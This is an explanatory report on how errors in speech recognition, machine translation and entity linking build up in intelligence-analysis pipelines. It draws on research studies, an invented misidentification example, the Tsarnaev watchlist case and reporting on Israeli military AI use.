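| Correct Telugu transcript | 3.63 |
| Software's Telugu transcript | 3.40 |
| Correct transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.74 |
| Software's transcript, machine-translated into English | 2.51 |

Recognition alone lowers the result by 0.23 of a grade and translation alone lowers it by 0.89, so translation causes most of the loss in this chain. An agency that can fund only one improvement should improve translation.

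Together the two stages produced a loss of 1.12, exactly the sum of their separate losses. In these figures the losses add up, although Akkiraju and colleagues describe the errors as compounding across stages. They also tried a second recognizer and a second translation model, which makes four pairings. In three of them the joint loss was equal to or smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and in the fourth it was larger by only 0.02.

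Those differences of hundredths are weak evidence, because two thirds of the grades changed when the researchers replaced Gemini with a smaller model to grade the same answers. The difference between 0.23 and 0.89 is more reliable because it is much larger.

The result of a substitution also depends on what counts as correct. When people translated the questions into English, the average grade was 3.52, so about 0.11 of the loss from translation comes from using English at all. One question asked for "our country's first satellite". Gemini correctly answered Aryabhata in Telugu, where "our country" implied India, but answered Sputnik in English, even though the translator had made no mistake.

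The effect of translation errors also depends on the next model in the chain. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handles Telugu badly, averaged 1.41 on the correct Telugu questions and 2.08 on machine translations of them. The translations had lost information, but they were in a language Llama could use. This is the closest these tests come to errors cancelling, since the information lost in translation hurt the scores less than Llama's weakness in Telugu did.

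When different stages fail on the same calls, fixing one stage helps less than its own failure rate suggests. In the invented example of clear and noisy calls, speech recognition fails on 10% of calls, but perfect transcripts would raise the chain's accuracy by only 5.5 points, from 74.8% to 80.3%, because many of the calls with corrected transcripts would fail at a later stage. If a call has gone wrong at two stages, correcting either one alone may leave the result wrong, so someone who tests one stage at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was at fault. It is safer to correct the first stage and keep that correction in place while correcting the second. These tests require a linguist to produce a correct transcript and a correct translation, so an agency can run them only on a sample of its calls.

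### Many steps in a row

Researchers have studied longer chains mostly by repeating one step. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by having them translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, each time starting from the latest English version. The study used 150 short documents from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts), six languages, and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Another language model scored factuality, the share of claims in the new version that the original text supported.

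Texts that went through French, German or Dutch kept most of their facts for much longer than texts that went through Thai. With Llama, the factuality score for news articles fell about 4.5 times as steeply through Thai as through French, and with Mistral it fell more than five times as steeply. The researchers suspect that the models had seen much less Thai in training.

One of the news items was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips through Thai, the story was nearly intact. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with the rock and an explosion. The number survived every time, so a check for "50,000" alone would have found nothing wrong, even though the currency and what the number measured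 had changed.

The researchers then sent texts through both French and Thai on each loop, choosing one of the two models at random for every translation. Factuality fell to 0.063 after ten loops and 0.04 after a hundred, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten loops, or thirty translations.

In smaller tests on 30 news articles with Llama, a lower temperature and a stricter prompt each reduced the drift. Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. With it set close to zero, factuality dropped slightly in the first two round trips through French and then stayed level. The stricter prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives examples in which round trips through French with GPT-4o-mini often reached a stable wording early or alternated between two nearly identical ones.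 Once a text is in a form that the model tends to reproduce, further steps change it little, but it may already contain errors by then.

These experiments can't supply a loss rate for an intelligence chain, because such a chain has perhaps five stages, not two hundred, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. Stronger models do much better at plain copying. In Zeng's tests, a strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six rewrites, and most of the loss happened in the first rewrite. The weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

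Zeng's models were told to pass on everything, but Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, told a capable model, Gemini 3 Flash, to share only "the important parts" of a short news story with the next copy of itself. In 100 separate chains of 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 details survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. Zeng attributes the collapses in earlier studies to weak models, or to stages that have to transform the text instead of copying it. In an intelligence chain every stage transforms the text, and the summarizer has to decide what is important. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a summarizer told to select what is important will still leave details out.

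### What an average hides

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on 20 successive edits to working documents such as accounts, recipes and subtitles. The edits came in pairs, a change and its reversal, so a perfect model would have restored the original document. Three leading models of spring 2026 lost 25% of the content on average.

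The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had 96.8% after the first pair of edits. The product rule assumes the same proportional loss at every pair, which would have left 72% after ten pairs, but the model still had 81%. The rule overstates the loss here too, even though this test involves neither speech nor translation.

Laban and colleagues found that documents came through most edits nearly unharmed, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits. These sudden failures account for about 80% of all the damage, although the average scores fall in a smooth curve. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no such failure. The typical document was therefore in much better shape than the model's 81% average suggests, while those that had a sudden failure were in much worse shape.

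Short tests were a poor guide to longer runs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first pair of edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. An analyst may notice a missing paragraph, but a wrong figure in a complete, well-written paragraph is much harder to spot.

Rare failures are also hard to catch in testing. If a chain swaps two people's names in one call out of a hundred, a test on 50 calls has a 60% chance of showing no swaps. If an agency then ran the chain on 10,000 calls a day, about a hundred of them would have swapped names.

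## Why do word error rate and BLEU miss the errors that matter?

Word error rate counts all errors equally, so it can rank a harmful transcript above a harmless one. Suppose someone in another invented call says this twenty-word sentence: "Karim Nasser told me that he will bring the new pipes over to the clinic in the morning on Thursday."

One recognizer outputs, "Karim Nasser told me he will bring these new pipes to the clinic in the morning on Thursday." It has dropped "that" and "over" and replaced "the" with "these", so its word error rate on the 20-word sentence is 3/20, or 15%. A second recognizer gets everything right except the surname, which it outputs as "Mansour", so its word error rate is 1/20, or 5%. By this measure the second transcript is three times as good. But an analyst would lose nothing by reading the first, while the second names the wrong man, and a delivery he had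 nothing to do with may then be added to his record.

Averaging over many calls doesn't solve the problem, because names are a small share of what people say. Suppose names make up 5% of the words. Recognizer A gets 20% of names and 4% of other words wrong, while recognizer B gets 5% of names and 6% of other words wrong. A has the lower overall error rate, 4.8% compared with 5.95%, even though it gets four times as many names wrong.

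A: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 4.8%

B: 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 6.0%

An agency that chose by word error rate would buy A, which gets names wrong four times as often.

Speech researchers have known for decades that a recognizer with a higher word error rate can make fewer errors in the facts that matter. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, compared two versions of a recognizer on 469 requests for travel information. One used ordinary statistics about which words follow which. The other used a model built around the facts the system needed, such as the departure city. The second version had a higher word error rate (12.0% against 8.2%) but led to fewer errors in those facts (9.8% against 11.6%). It wrote "the flights" for "that flies", which did no harm, whereas the ordinary version turned "Alaska airlines"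 into "last the airlines", losing the airline's name. With a recognizer better matched to the recordings, the advantage on facts almost disappeared (8.8% against 9.0%).

In a more recent medical study, *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 imperfect machine transcripts of patient utterances, taken from real calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations. Two clinicians judged whether each transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. None of the standard scores reliably separated the dangerous transcripts from the harmless ones. BLEU and similar scores did worst, and word error rate did somewhat better. The transcripts were unusually bad, with about half the words wrong on average, so the result may not carry over to cleaner ones. But even in a cleaner transcript, word error rate would count "there isn't some extra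 bleeding" for "there is some extra bleeding" as one error, the same as a harmless one-word mistake.

### A missing "not"

BLEU has a similar weakness. Suppose a human translator writes: "Nasser will not deliver the pipes to the clinic on Thursday morning." One machine produces the same sentence without "not". Another writes, correctly, "On Thursday morning Nasser is not bringing the pipes to the clinic." These are the BLEU calculations for the two outputs, ignoring capitals:

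| Matching sequences | "Not" dropped | Correct rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 11 of 11 | 10 of 12 |
| Two words | 9 of 10 | 6 of 11 |
| Three words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Four words | 6 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Length penalty | × 0.91 | none |
| BLEU | 78 | 45 |

The score is the fourth root of the product of the four proportions, multiplied by the length penalty. The translation that means the opposite of the original scores 78, and the accurate one scores 45. Engineers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of the chance mismatches in wording, but in a set of thousands of sentences one missing "not" has practically no effect on the score.

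BLEU often gives good translations low scores. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested language models on the Greek of the ancient physician Galen. Human evaluators gave one ChatGPT translation a near-perfect 95.7, but its BLEU score was 9.1. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), the organizers of WMT, an annual translation competition, had concluded by 2022 that scores based on overlapping words correlate poorly with human ratings, and recommended abandoning them.

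### How many wrong words can a summary take?

In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) ran the most systematic test of how transcription errors affect later stages. They converted correct transcripts of English conversations into speech with one synthetic voice, then added echo, plus office noise at five strengths. They transcribed the clean and noisy recordings with a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. This gave them seven versions of each conversation (the correct text, one transcript of the clean recording and five of the noisy ones), with word error rates from 0 to about 0.9.

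Four small language models from 2024 (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) used these transcripts to summarize meetings, answer questions about interviews and court cases, and label single utterances as statements, questions and so on. For each model and task, Shapira and colleagues looked for the lowest word error rate at which the results became significantly worse than with the correct text. For summaries, that rate was about 0.2, but it ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3 to 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini. For question answering, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.34.

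A summary whose quality has not measurably dropped at a word error rate of 0.2 may still contain wrong names. GPT-4o-mini compared two summaries at a time with a reference summary and chose the one with better overall quality, so a well-written summary with one wrong surname could easily win. The threshold also depends on the test's precision, since a drop in quality counts only if it exceeds the margin of error. The thresholds for labeling utterances were higher, at 0.44 to 0.71, mainly because the margins were wide and the models were poor at the task even with correct text.

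The researchers also used the correct transcripts to repair one kind of word at a time, leaving all other errors in place. They divided the relative improvement in the results by the square root of the drop in word error rate, so a repair did well if it helped a lot while changing little. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini:

| Words repaired | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.50 | 0.31 |
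| All content words | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Nouns | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Non-content words | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Verbs | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Adverbs | −0.02 | 0.07 |

All four models gained most from named entities in question answering, as did three of the four in summarization. The exception was Llama 3.1, which gained more from nouns in general. In the labeling task, named entities helped only GPT-4o-mini.

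The same experiment shows that very different transcripts can have the same word error rate. Repairing the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in transcripts of the noisiest recordings cut the word error rate from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Summaries of these repaired transcripts were much better than summaries of unrepaired transcripts with a word error rate of about 0.4.

All of this used English speech in a computer voice, with no mumbling or overlapping speakers, and models that are now old. Current models probably tolerate more noise because they are better at guessing a damaged word from its context, though context helps less with surnames.

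The thresholds have already been used for languages other than English. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding*, a project partly funded by DARPA, Picheny (2026) transcribed YouTube videos in seven languages, including Russian, Turkish and Hebrew. The average error rate was about 30%, and extra training on similar videos lowered it to about 22%. Picheny compares these figures with the ranges from Shapira and colleagues, which would put the system at the edge of what a summarizer can tolerate before the extra training and within it afterward. This is a reasonable first guess but a shaky one, because the project counted wrong characters instead of wrong words for Mandarin and Japanese, and a threshold for one can't be converted into a threshold for the other.

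Word error rate usually excludes punctuation, although missing punctuation did a lot of damage to the Nepali translations described earlier. In *Assessing the Semantic Space Bias Caused by ASR Error Propagation*, Tündik, Kaszás and Szaszák (2019) found that punctuation errors affected summaries more than word errors did.

### What the scores are good for

Both scores take few resources to compute, and anyone with the same test set can recompute them. They require no judgment about which words are important, so laboratories can compare systems across countries and years. A large difference in score usually means a real difference in usefulness.

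*PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of models that work with Persian audio, found that models with lower word error rates did better at translation, reading comprehension and entity extraction. The link was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge. But the models' average word error rates ranged from 0.36 to 4.20 (the rate can exceed 1 if the software inserts enough words that nobody said), and almost any score would separate models that different.

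*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared models' translation scores with their results on other multilingual tests. Scores computed with neural networks had median correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, and BLEU reached 0.87 to 0.90 on one reasoning test. These correlations are a good reason to use translation scores to identify generally capable models, but they are no guide to whether a particular translation is safe to rely on.

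The scores become much less informative for good systems. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used a checklist to test whether translations did what the speaker needed, and compared the results with four automatic scores. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations in the top quarter on each score, 10% to 12% did badly on the checklist. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% did very well. An analyst who used such a score to decide which translations to check would waste most of their effort on good translations and miss some bad ones.

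*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), a tiny comparison of three models on two West African languages, shows the same pattern. In Fongbe, human raters put Gemini far ahead, and Gemini also had the highest BLEU score. In Hausa, where the two best models were close, Claude had the highest BLEU score but the raters preferred GPT-4o.

Readers can even do worse on a simple task when they use translations from a model with higher quality scores. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) tested models on 360 short English texts, each about one person, translated into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. EuroLLM 22B had the highest quality scores in all three languages, but readers counted correctly in only 77% to 81% of its translations. They counted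 correctly in 87% to 89% of those from Gemma 3 12B, which scored slightly lower. A common mistake was to switch between "he" and "she", which made one person seem like two. In an intelligence report, the same mistake could lead an analyst to believe that a suspect had an accomplice.

Mohammed and colleagues also had copies of a language model play a version of the board game Diplomacy, with machine translation between two groups of players. The translators often added a phrase such as "here is the translation". The more often this happened, the lower the quality score (a correlation of −0.93), but the added phrases had almost no relation to failed moves in the game (0.03). The translators also turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times. These errors had no clear relation to the quality score (0.08), but games with more of them had somewhat more conflicts on the board (0.34). That link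 is weak and may not be causal. Still, the score did not measure what the players needed, since it fell sharply with added phrases but hardly changed when "disarmament" became "armament".

### Replacement scores

The simplest fix is to score only the words that matter. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) defines *entity error rate* as the share of names and other key terms in the correct transcript that the software fails to get completely right. If the entities in the twenty-word example are Karim Nasser, the clinic and Thursday, the transcript with three harmless errors has an entity error rate of 0% and the one with the wrong surname has 33%, which matches how an analyst would rank them.

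Someone still has to decide which differences count as errors. Word error rate treats "5 lakh" and "five hundred thousand" as different, though a lakh is an Indian unit equal to 100,000. *The TTS-STT Flywheel* (2026) therefore compares sums of money by value and allows small differences in the spelling of names. Arabic names in Latin letters need similar leniency, but a rule loose enough to accept "Naser" for "Nasser" may also accept "Nasir", which could be a different person's name.

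Engineers could instead score every word and give names more weight, but as *KeyASRBench* (2026) points out, nobody knows whether a wrong name should count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a wrong filler word. *KeyASRBench* uses a fixed list of key phrases and marks each one right or wrong. An agency could easily make such a list from the names it already follows, but the list would not cover a name new to the agency, which may be the most valuable one in the call.

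*Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, notes that entity scores can miss critical errors in verbs. A transcript that wrongly says Nasser "will not bring" the pipes still gets a perfect entity score if the names, place and day are correct. Correcting verbs brought little benefit in the repair experiment, but that result was an average over ordinary meetings, so we can infer little from it about a single sentence whose meaning depends on the verb.

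*Meaning-based scores* are meant to cover the whole sentence. *Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for speech recognition. A neural network turns the correct sentence and the software's version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the distance between the two lists. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with people's judgments of English transcripts. The best versions of semantic distance agreed with people most often, and word error rate agreed least. Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words also matched people's judgments better, and it takes no extra work.

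Such scores can fail badly on unfamiliar material. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) tested three of them on 1,444 translations of Chinese social media posts and found that the best had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, while another, BERTScore, had a slightly negative correlation. The scores can also fall only slightly when a translation is disastrously wrong. In the Galen study, human ratings of the catastrophic passages were 56.7 points below the rest, but COMET, a widely used neural score, fell by only 4.8%. A swapped surname is likely to be especially hard for these scores to detect, since "Karim Nasser brings pipes" and "Karim Mansour brings pipes" are close in meaning, even though the difference matters to someone looking for one of the two men.

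A language model can judge transcripts if it is told which errors are dangerous. Ellis and colleagues built such a judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it matched the clinicians' agreed labels in 90% of 50 test cases. The two clinicians, working separately, had matched them in 94% and 80%, so the result is impressive, though the test was small. The judge needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it can grade a speech recognizer on a sample of calls but can't check new calls.

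The most direct method is to score the final task. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) has a language model write questions about the key facts in a text and then tests whether the translation leads to the right answers. "Who is bringing the pipes?" would expose the wrong surname, and "Will he bring them?" the missing "not". If the chain ends in a summary, someone would also have to check it for invented content.

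Even task scores can mislead. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) trained language models to sort sentences from UN Security Council documents into types of conflict and cooperation. The models often did slightly better on machine translations than on text by professional UN writers and translators. For violent or other physical conflict in English, the best machine-translated version scored 0.908 and the professional text 0.890. The translation software had replaced rare and specialist words with common ones, which made the sentences easier to sort. A researcher looking only at the task score would have concluded that the machine translation was better, though it had lost vocabulary that an analyst might need.

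Any score also becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to build their systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked that year's competition entries by automatic scores, but warned that the ranking might favor systems that use similar scores to choose among several possible translations. The official ranking was to come from human evaluation.

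Even a perfect count of errors would not show which system to buy. In a US Army Research Laboratory study, *Task-based Evaluation of Machine Translation (MT) Engines*, Voss and Tate (2006) had 59 people pick out who, when and where from Arabic news translated by three systems. One system led to the fewest wrong answers, but it tied with a cruder one on right answers, and all three tied on how much readers missed. *Combining Evaluation Metrics Via Loss Functions* (Tate and Voss, 2006) therefore proposed ranking systems by how much each kind of error harms the user.

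In an invented example, system A leads readers to miss 30% of the names and get 5% wrong, while system B leads them to miss 10% and get 15% wrong. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, B is better, with an error score of 25 to A's 35. If a wrong name is four times as harmful as a missing one, A is better, with a score of 50 to B's 70. B would suit an office that uses translations to decide which calls a linguist should hear, and A would suit one that puts names from the translations into reports.

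## How does one error become a lasting record about a person?

A wrong name does limited harm while it stays in a transcript, because anyone who opens the transcript can usually play the recording too. The harm grows once software copies the name into a database entry about a person. Analysts search, count and set alerts on those entries, mostly without looking at the sentence they came from.

Speech recognition is also weakest on names. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025) report in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* that error rates for names remain high even in systems that do very well on general speech. They had a language model revise doubtful names in recordings of MIT courses, using the sound of the word and the surrounding text. This cut the error rate for names by up to 30%, which still leaves at least 70% of the errors.

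### Finding the names in a sentence

Extraction software usually gives every word a label. In "Karim Nasser will deliver the pipes", it labels "Karim" as the start of a person's name, "Nasser" as its continuation and "will" as not part of any name. It then copies each name into the matching field of a form. The software can miss a name, give it the wrong type, mark too many or too few words, or mark a name where there is none. Names are harder to find in Arabic because it has no capital letters and many names are also ordinary words (*karim* means "generous").

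In *CV-18 NER*, Saidi, Elleuch and Bougares (2026) tested this on recordings of people reading Arabic sentences aloud, with 21 types of entity to find. They calculated a label error rate in the same way as a word error rate. It was 51.3% for the best cascade, which used separate models for speech recognition and extraction, and 37.0% for the best direct model, which wrote the words and labels together from the audio.

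A better transcript did not guarantee better extraction. The lowest word error rate of any recognizer was 15.1%, but the best cascade used a recognizer with a rate of 22.0%. The speech was standard Arabic read from a script, and the models were trained on only about eight hours of recordings. Saidi and colleagues had also removed every sentence without an entity, so the test could not show how often the software finds an entity in a sentence that has none.

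Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn*, looked at that kind of mistake in English recordings from the European Parliament. Even when the words were right, cascades included too many of them in an entity 3.5 to 4 times as often as direct models did, for example by marking "three years later" as the date when only "three years" was correct. Completely false entities were only 1.5 times as common in the cascades. These matter more to someone whose name might end up in a file, but an extra word can also do damage, because a name with a stray word attached may not match the person's existing record.

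Better speech recognition would not have removed these errors, since the extraction model made more of them when it worked from correct transcripts. The direct models also made errors, such as when one misrecognized "patriarchy" as "turkey" and labeled it a place. In a related test of locating entities in the recording, 81% of the audio that a direct model marked belonged to an entity, compared with 58% for a cascade. But the direct model found only 52% of the entity audio, while the cascade found 79%. An agency that switched from this cascade to this direct model would file fewer false names but miss more real ones. Both models were fairly old, and Pasad took the error analysis from an earlier paper, so the ratios may not hold for current systems.

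### "Nasr" or "Nasser"?

Suppose the line crackles during the invented call of 4 May, and the speech recognition model writes the surname "Nasser" as "Nasr". These are different names, but in Arabic script "Nasser" has only one extra letter, which marks the long "a". The short vowel in its second syllable doesn't appear because Arabic writing normally leaves short vowels out.

The name then has to be *transliterated*, or written in another alphabet. The spelling depends on the writer and on whether they learned English or French. Two different Arabic names can also become identical, since Arabic has two letters that English speakers both write as "s". Because spellings vary, software that links records cannot require an exact match, so it counts similar names as partial matches.

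Suppose that in this system the name counts for 80% of the score and other clues, such as the town, for 20%, and that any record scoring at least 0.85 is a possible match. Two records qualify:

| Record | Name | Other clues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim Nasr | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Karim Nasser | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The plumbing dealer fits the other clues perfectly. He lives in the same town as the clinic and has delivered there before. Karim Nasr lives elsewhere, and the police once questioned him about smuggling weapons. But Nasr's name matches the transcript exactly, so the software picks him. If the transcript had contained the right surname, the dealer would have scored 1.00 and Nasr 0.79, which is too low to qualify.

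The scores measure resemblance and are not probabilities, since the man on his way to the clinic can't be 91% likely to be one person and 88% likely to be another. The software apparently could hardly tell the two apart. But the delivery entry has one field for the person, and the software fills it with "Karim Nasr". Fixed fields make a database useful because software can search and count them, but a search for Nasr's deliveries has to either include this one or leave it out. The database may keep the 0.91 in another column, but without the other candidate's 0.88, a reader can't see how close the match was.

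The summarizer takes its description of the man from the linked record, so its line changes from "Plumbing dealer Karim Nasser to deliver pipes to clinic, 7 May" to "Suspected arms smuggler Karim Nasr to deliver pipes to clinic, 7 May." The only mistake was in a surname, but it makes the pipes look like part of a weapon.

On Tuesday the caller phones Nasser to ask whether the pipes are ready. Like most friends, they don't use surnames. The software matches the conversation to the delivery it already has on file and adds Nasser's phone number to Nasr's record. From then on, it identifies Nasr by that number. By the end of June, Nasr's record contains forty calls that he had no part in. All forty are there because a surname was misheard on 4 May, but to an analyst they look like forty pieces of evidence about one man.

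### Merges, splits and missed alerts

Nasr's record is now a *false merge*, a single record that mixes two people. There is also a *false split*, because information about Nasser is spread over two records, and his own has nothing new after 4 May. An analyst who has asked for an alert whenever Nasser comes up gets no alerts and may think he has stopped using the phone.

Changing the threshold would not solve this. At 0.90, only Nasr would qualify, so the wrong match would look like a clear case. At 0.95, neither man would qualify, and the software would create a third record for a Karim who does not exist. A stricter threshold generally means fewer merges and more splits. Having a person review close results would help more, since these two scores are only 0.03 apart, but common names would produce a great many close results.

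US government records falsely split Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in April 2013, into separate identities. The error came from a translated document, not from speech recognition. The Inspectors General (2014) of the intelligence community, the CIA and two departments reconstructed what happened.

In March 2011 Russia's security service, the FSB, warned the FBI that Tsarnaev was a follower of radical Islam and was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. The FBI's English translation spelled his surname "Tsarnayev". That was reasonable because, as the FBI later pointed out, Cyrillic names have no standard spelling in Latin letters. The Russian memorandum also gave two possible birth dates, in 1987 and 1988, both wrong.

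An FBI agent in Boston soon found the usual spelling of the name and the real birth date, which was in 1986. At his request, a customs officer entered both in TECS, a database that border authorities use to check travelers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014) dates that entry to 22 March 2011. The FBI closed its assessment in June after finding no link to terrorism.

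The CIA later received the same warning from the FSB and in October passed it on, with the wrong details, for the terrorist watchlist. The watchlist entry produced four more TECS records, which combined "Tsarnayev" and a possible variant of the name with the two wrong birth dates. TECS now had one correct record and four wrong ones for the same man, seven months after an agent had established the right details. In December an analyst on an FBI-led task force noticed that the new entry and the closed Boston case were based on the same Russian information. The task force did not report the closed case to the center that had created the entry, because its practice at the time did not require it to.

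Tsarnaev spent the first half of 2012 in Russia. In July he flew back to New York, where border officers admitted him without further questions. ABC News' *Congressional Report Confirms Boston Bomber Name Misspelled in Security Database* (2014) and Government Executive's *Missed Cues and Clerical Errors Allowed Tamerlan Tsarnaev to Slip By* (2014), both reporting on the House committee's findings, attributed the missed check to the misspelling of his name.

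The Inspectors General, reporting two weeks later, gave a different reason. The display setting of the correct record had changed in March 2012, so officers checking arriving passengers no longer saw it. They also cited differences in customs procedures, but not the spelling. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the record with the right name failed. The spelling may still have mattered, since the four watchlist records could have been a backup if they had matched his documents. Nobody can know whether questioning him at the airport would have prevented the bombing.

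Later that year, immigration officials checking Tsarnaev's citizenship application forgot to search for one of his aliases, "Tamer Tsarnayev". According to the Inspectors General, that search would not have found the watchlist records either.

### Calls attached to profiles in Israel

The most detailed public account of how translated calls feed into records about people is an Associated Press investigation from February 2025. Its reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and employees of American technology companies. They also reviewed internal company documents. Most interviewees were anonymous.

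According to one intelligence officer, the army uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. It can then cross-check this material with its own targeting systems. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, report that the intercepted calls attached to a person's profile show the time of the call and the names and numbers of the people on it. An officer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or even see a translated transcript, so an officer in a hurry can see that two people spoke without checking what they said.

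An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty Arabic-to-Hebrew machine translation. According to a longer version of their Associated Press story, the Arabic word for "payment" can also mean the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. In one case the software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. People who had only been talking about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the mistake.

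The same officer said several people's profiles had a spreadsheet attached with the Arabic title "finals". It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students in one area of Gaza, and the system had misidentified them as potential militants. He said the list was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake. The Associated Press does not explain whether a translation error, the extraction of the names or something else caused it.

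Records of this kind can also feed further calculations. Lavender, an Israeli system, ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. An officer who had used it said the ranking draws on intercepted phone calls and family ties, among other things. A call attached to the wrong person could therefore raise that person's score, and someone looking at the score would not see the call.

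The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. It also said that its analysts work with high-ranking officers to examine targets independently, and that the tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It declined to answer detailed written questions about its use of commercial AI.

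The officer's account is compatible with the rule, since in the "payment" case someone did review the translation and missed the error. Both detailed cases come from this one anonymous officer, who caught the mistake in time in each. They show that such errors reached people's files, but they can't show how often this happened or how many errors nobody caught.

Tracing an error is much harder after a strike. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source familiar with the strike confirmed to the Associated Press that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have happened at any point, for example if earlier faulty information had flagged the wrong house. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had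 helped select the target. The reporting does not connect the strike to a mistranslated call.

### Why a corrected transcript leaves the record wrong

Suppose that in July a linguist listens to the invented call of 4 May, hears "Nasser" and corrects the transcript. The translation, the delivery entry, the summary and the alert still contain "Nasr", because they are separate files that the software made from the old transcript. They would update automatically only if the system's builders had stored which output came from which input and arranged for the later stages to run again.

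Even running them again would fix only part of the damage. The software would attach the delivery to the right man, because the dealer scores highest with the correct surname. But the forty later calls contain no surname, so the software attached them by phone number. That number is still in Nasr's record, and the software would attach the calls to him again. Somebody has to remove the number first and then rerun all forty calls. That person needs to know that the number came from the Tuesday call, and that the software identified the man on that call only through the misheard name.

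Copies outside the system are even harder to correct. Tsarnaev's watchlist entry went into TECS and the State Department's system for checking passport and visa applicants, and for over a year it was also on a list for screening airline passengers. In the invented case, the analyst's finished report may have gone to a dozen offices. Some of them may have opened their own files on Nasr, and recalling the report would not close those files.

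The merge also gets harder to undo the longer it lasts. If Nasr himself makes calls in May and June, the software correctly adds them to the same record, next to Nasser's. By July, anyone who wants to separate the two men's calls has to go through them one by one and work out who is speaking, usually by listening to the audio. Deleting everything after 4 May would also delete Nasr's own calls.

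## When do the models invent content?

In the fictional call, the wrong surname "Nasr" came from a real sound, but models also write names and whole sentences that correspond to nothing in their input. This *invented content*, often called hallucination, can enter wherever a model writes text, whether in speech recognition, translation or summaries.

All these models write a few letters or a word at a time, and each time they pick something probable given the input and the text so far. For speech recognition, Bayes' rule shows what happens when the input is weak:

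P(text | sound) ∝ P(sound | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate text fits the recording, and the second is how common such a text is. On a clear line the fit decides, because few texts could have produced the sound. If the recording is only static, every text fits about equally badly, so the most common one wins. (Current recognizers learn the left side directly instead of calculating the two factors, but they behave in much the same way.)

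A model could learn to return an empty transcript for static, which is the correct output, but developers usually cut their training recordings down to the parts where somebody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that such recordings contain almost no examples in which the correct output is nothing.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

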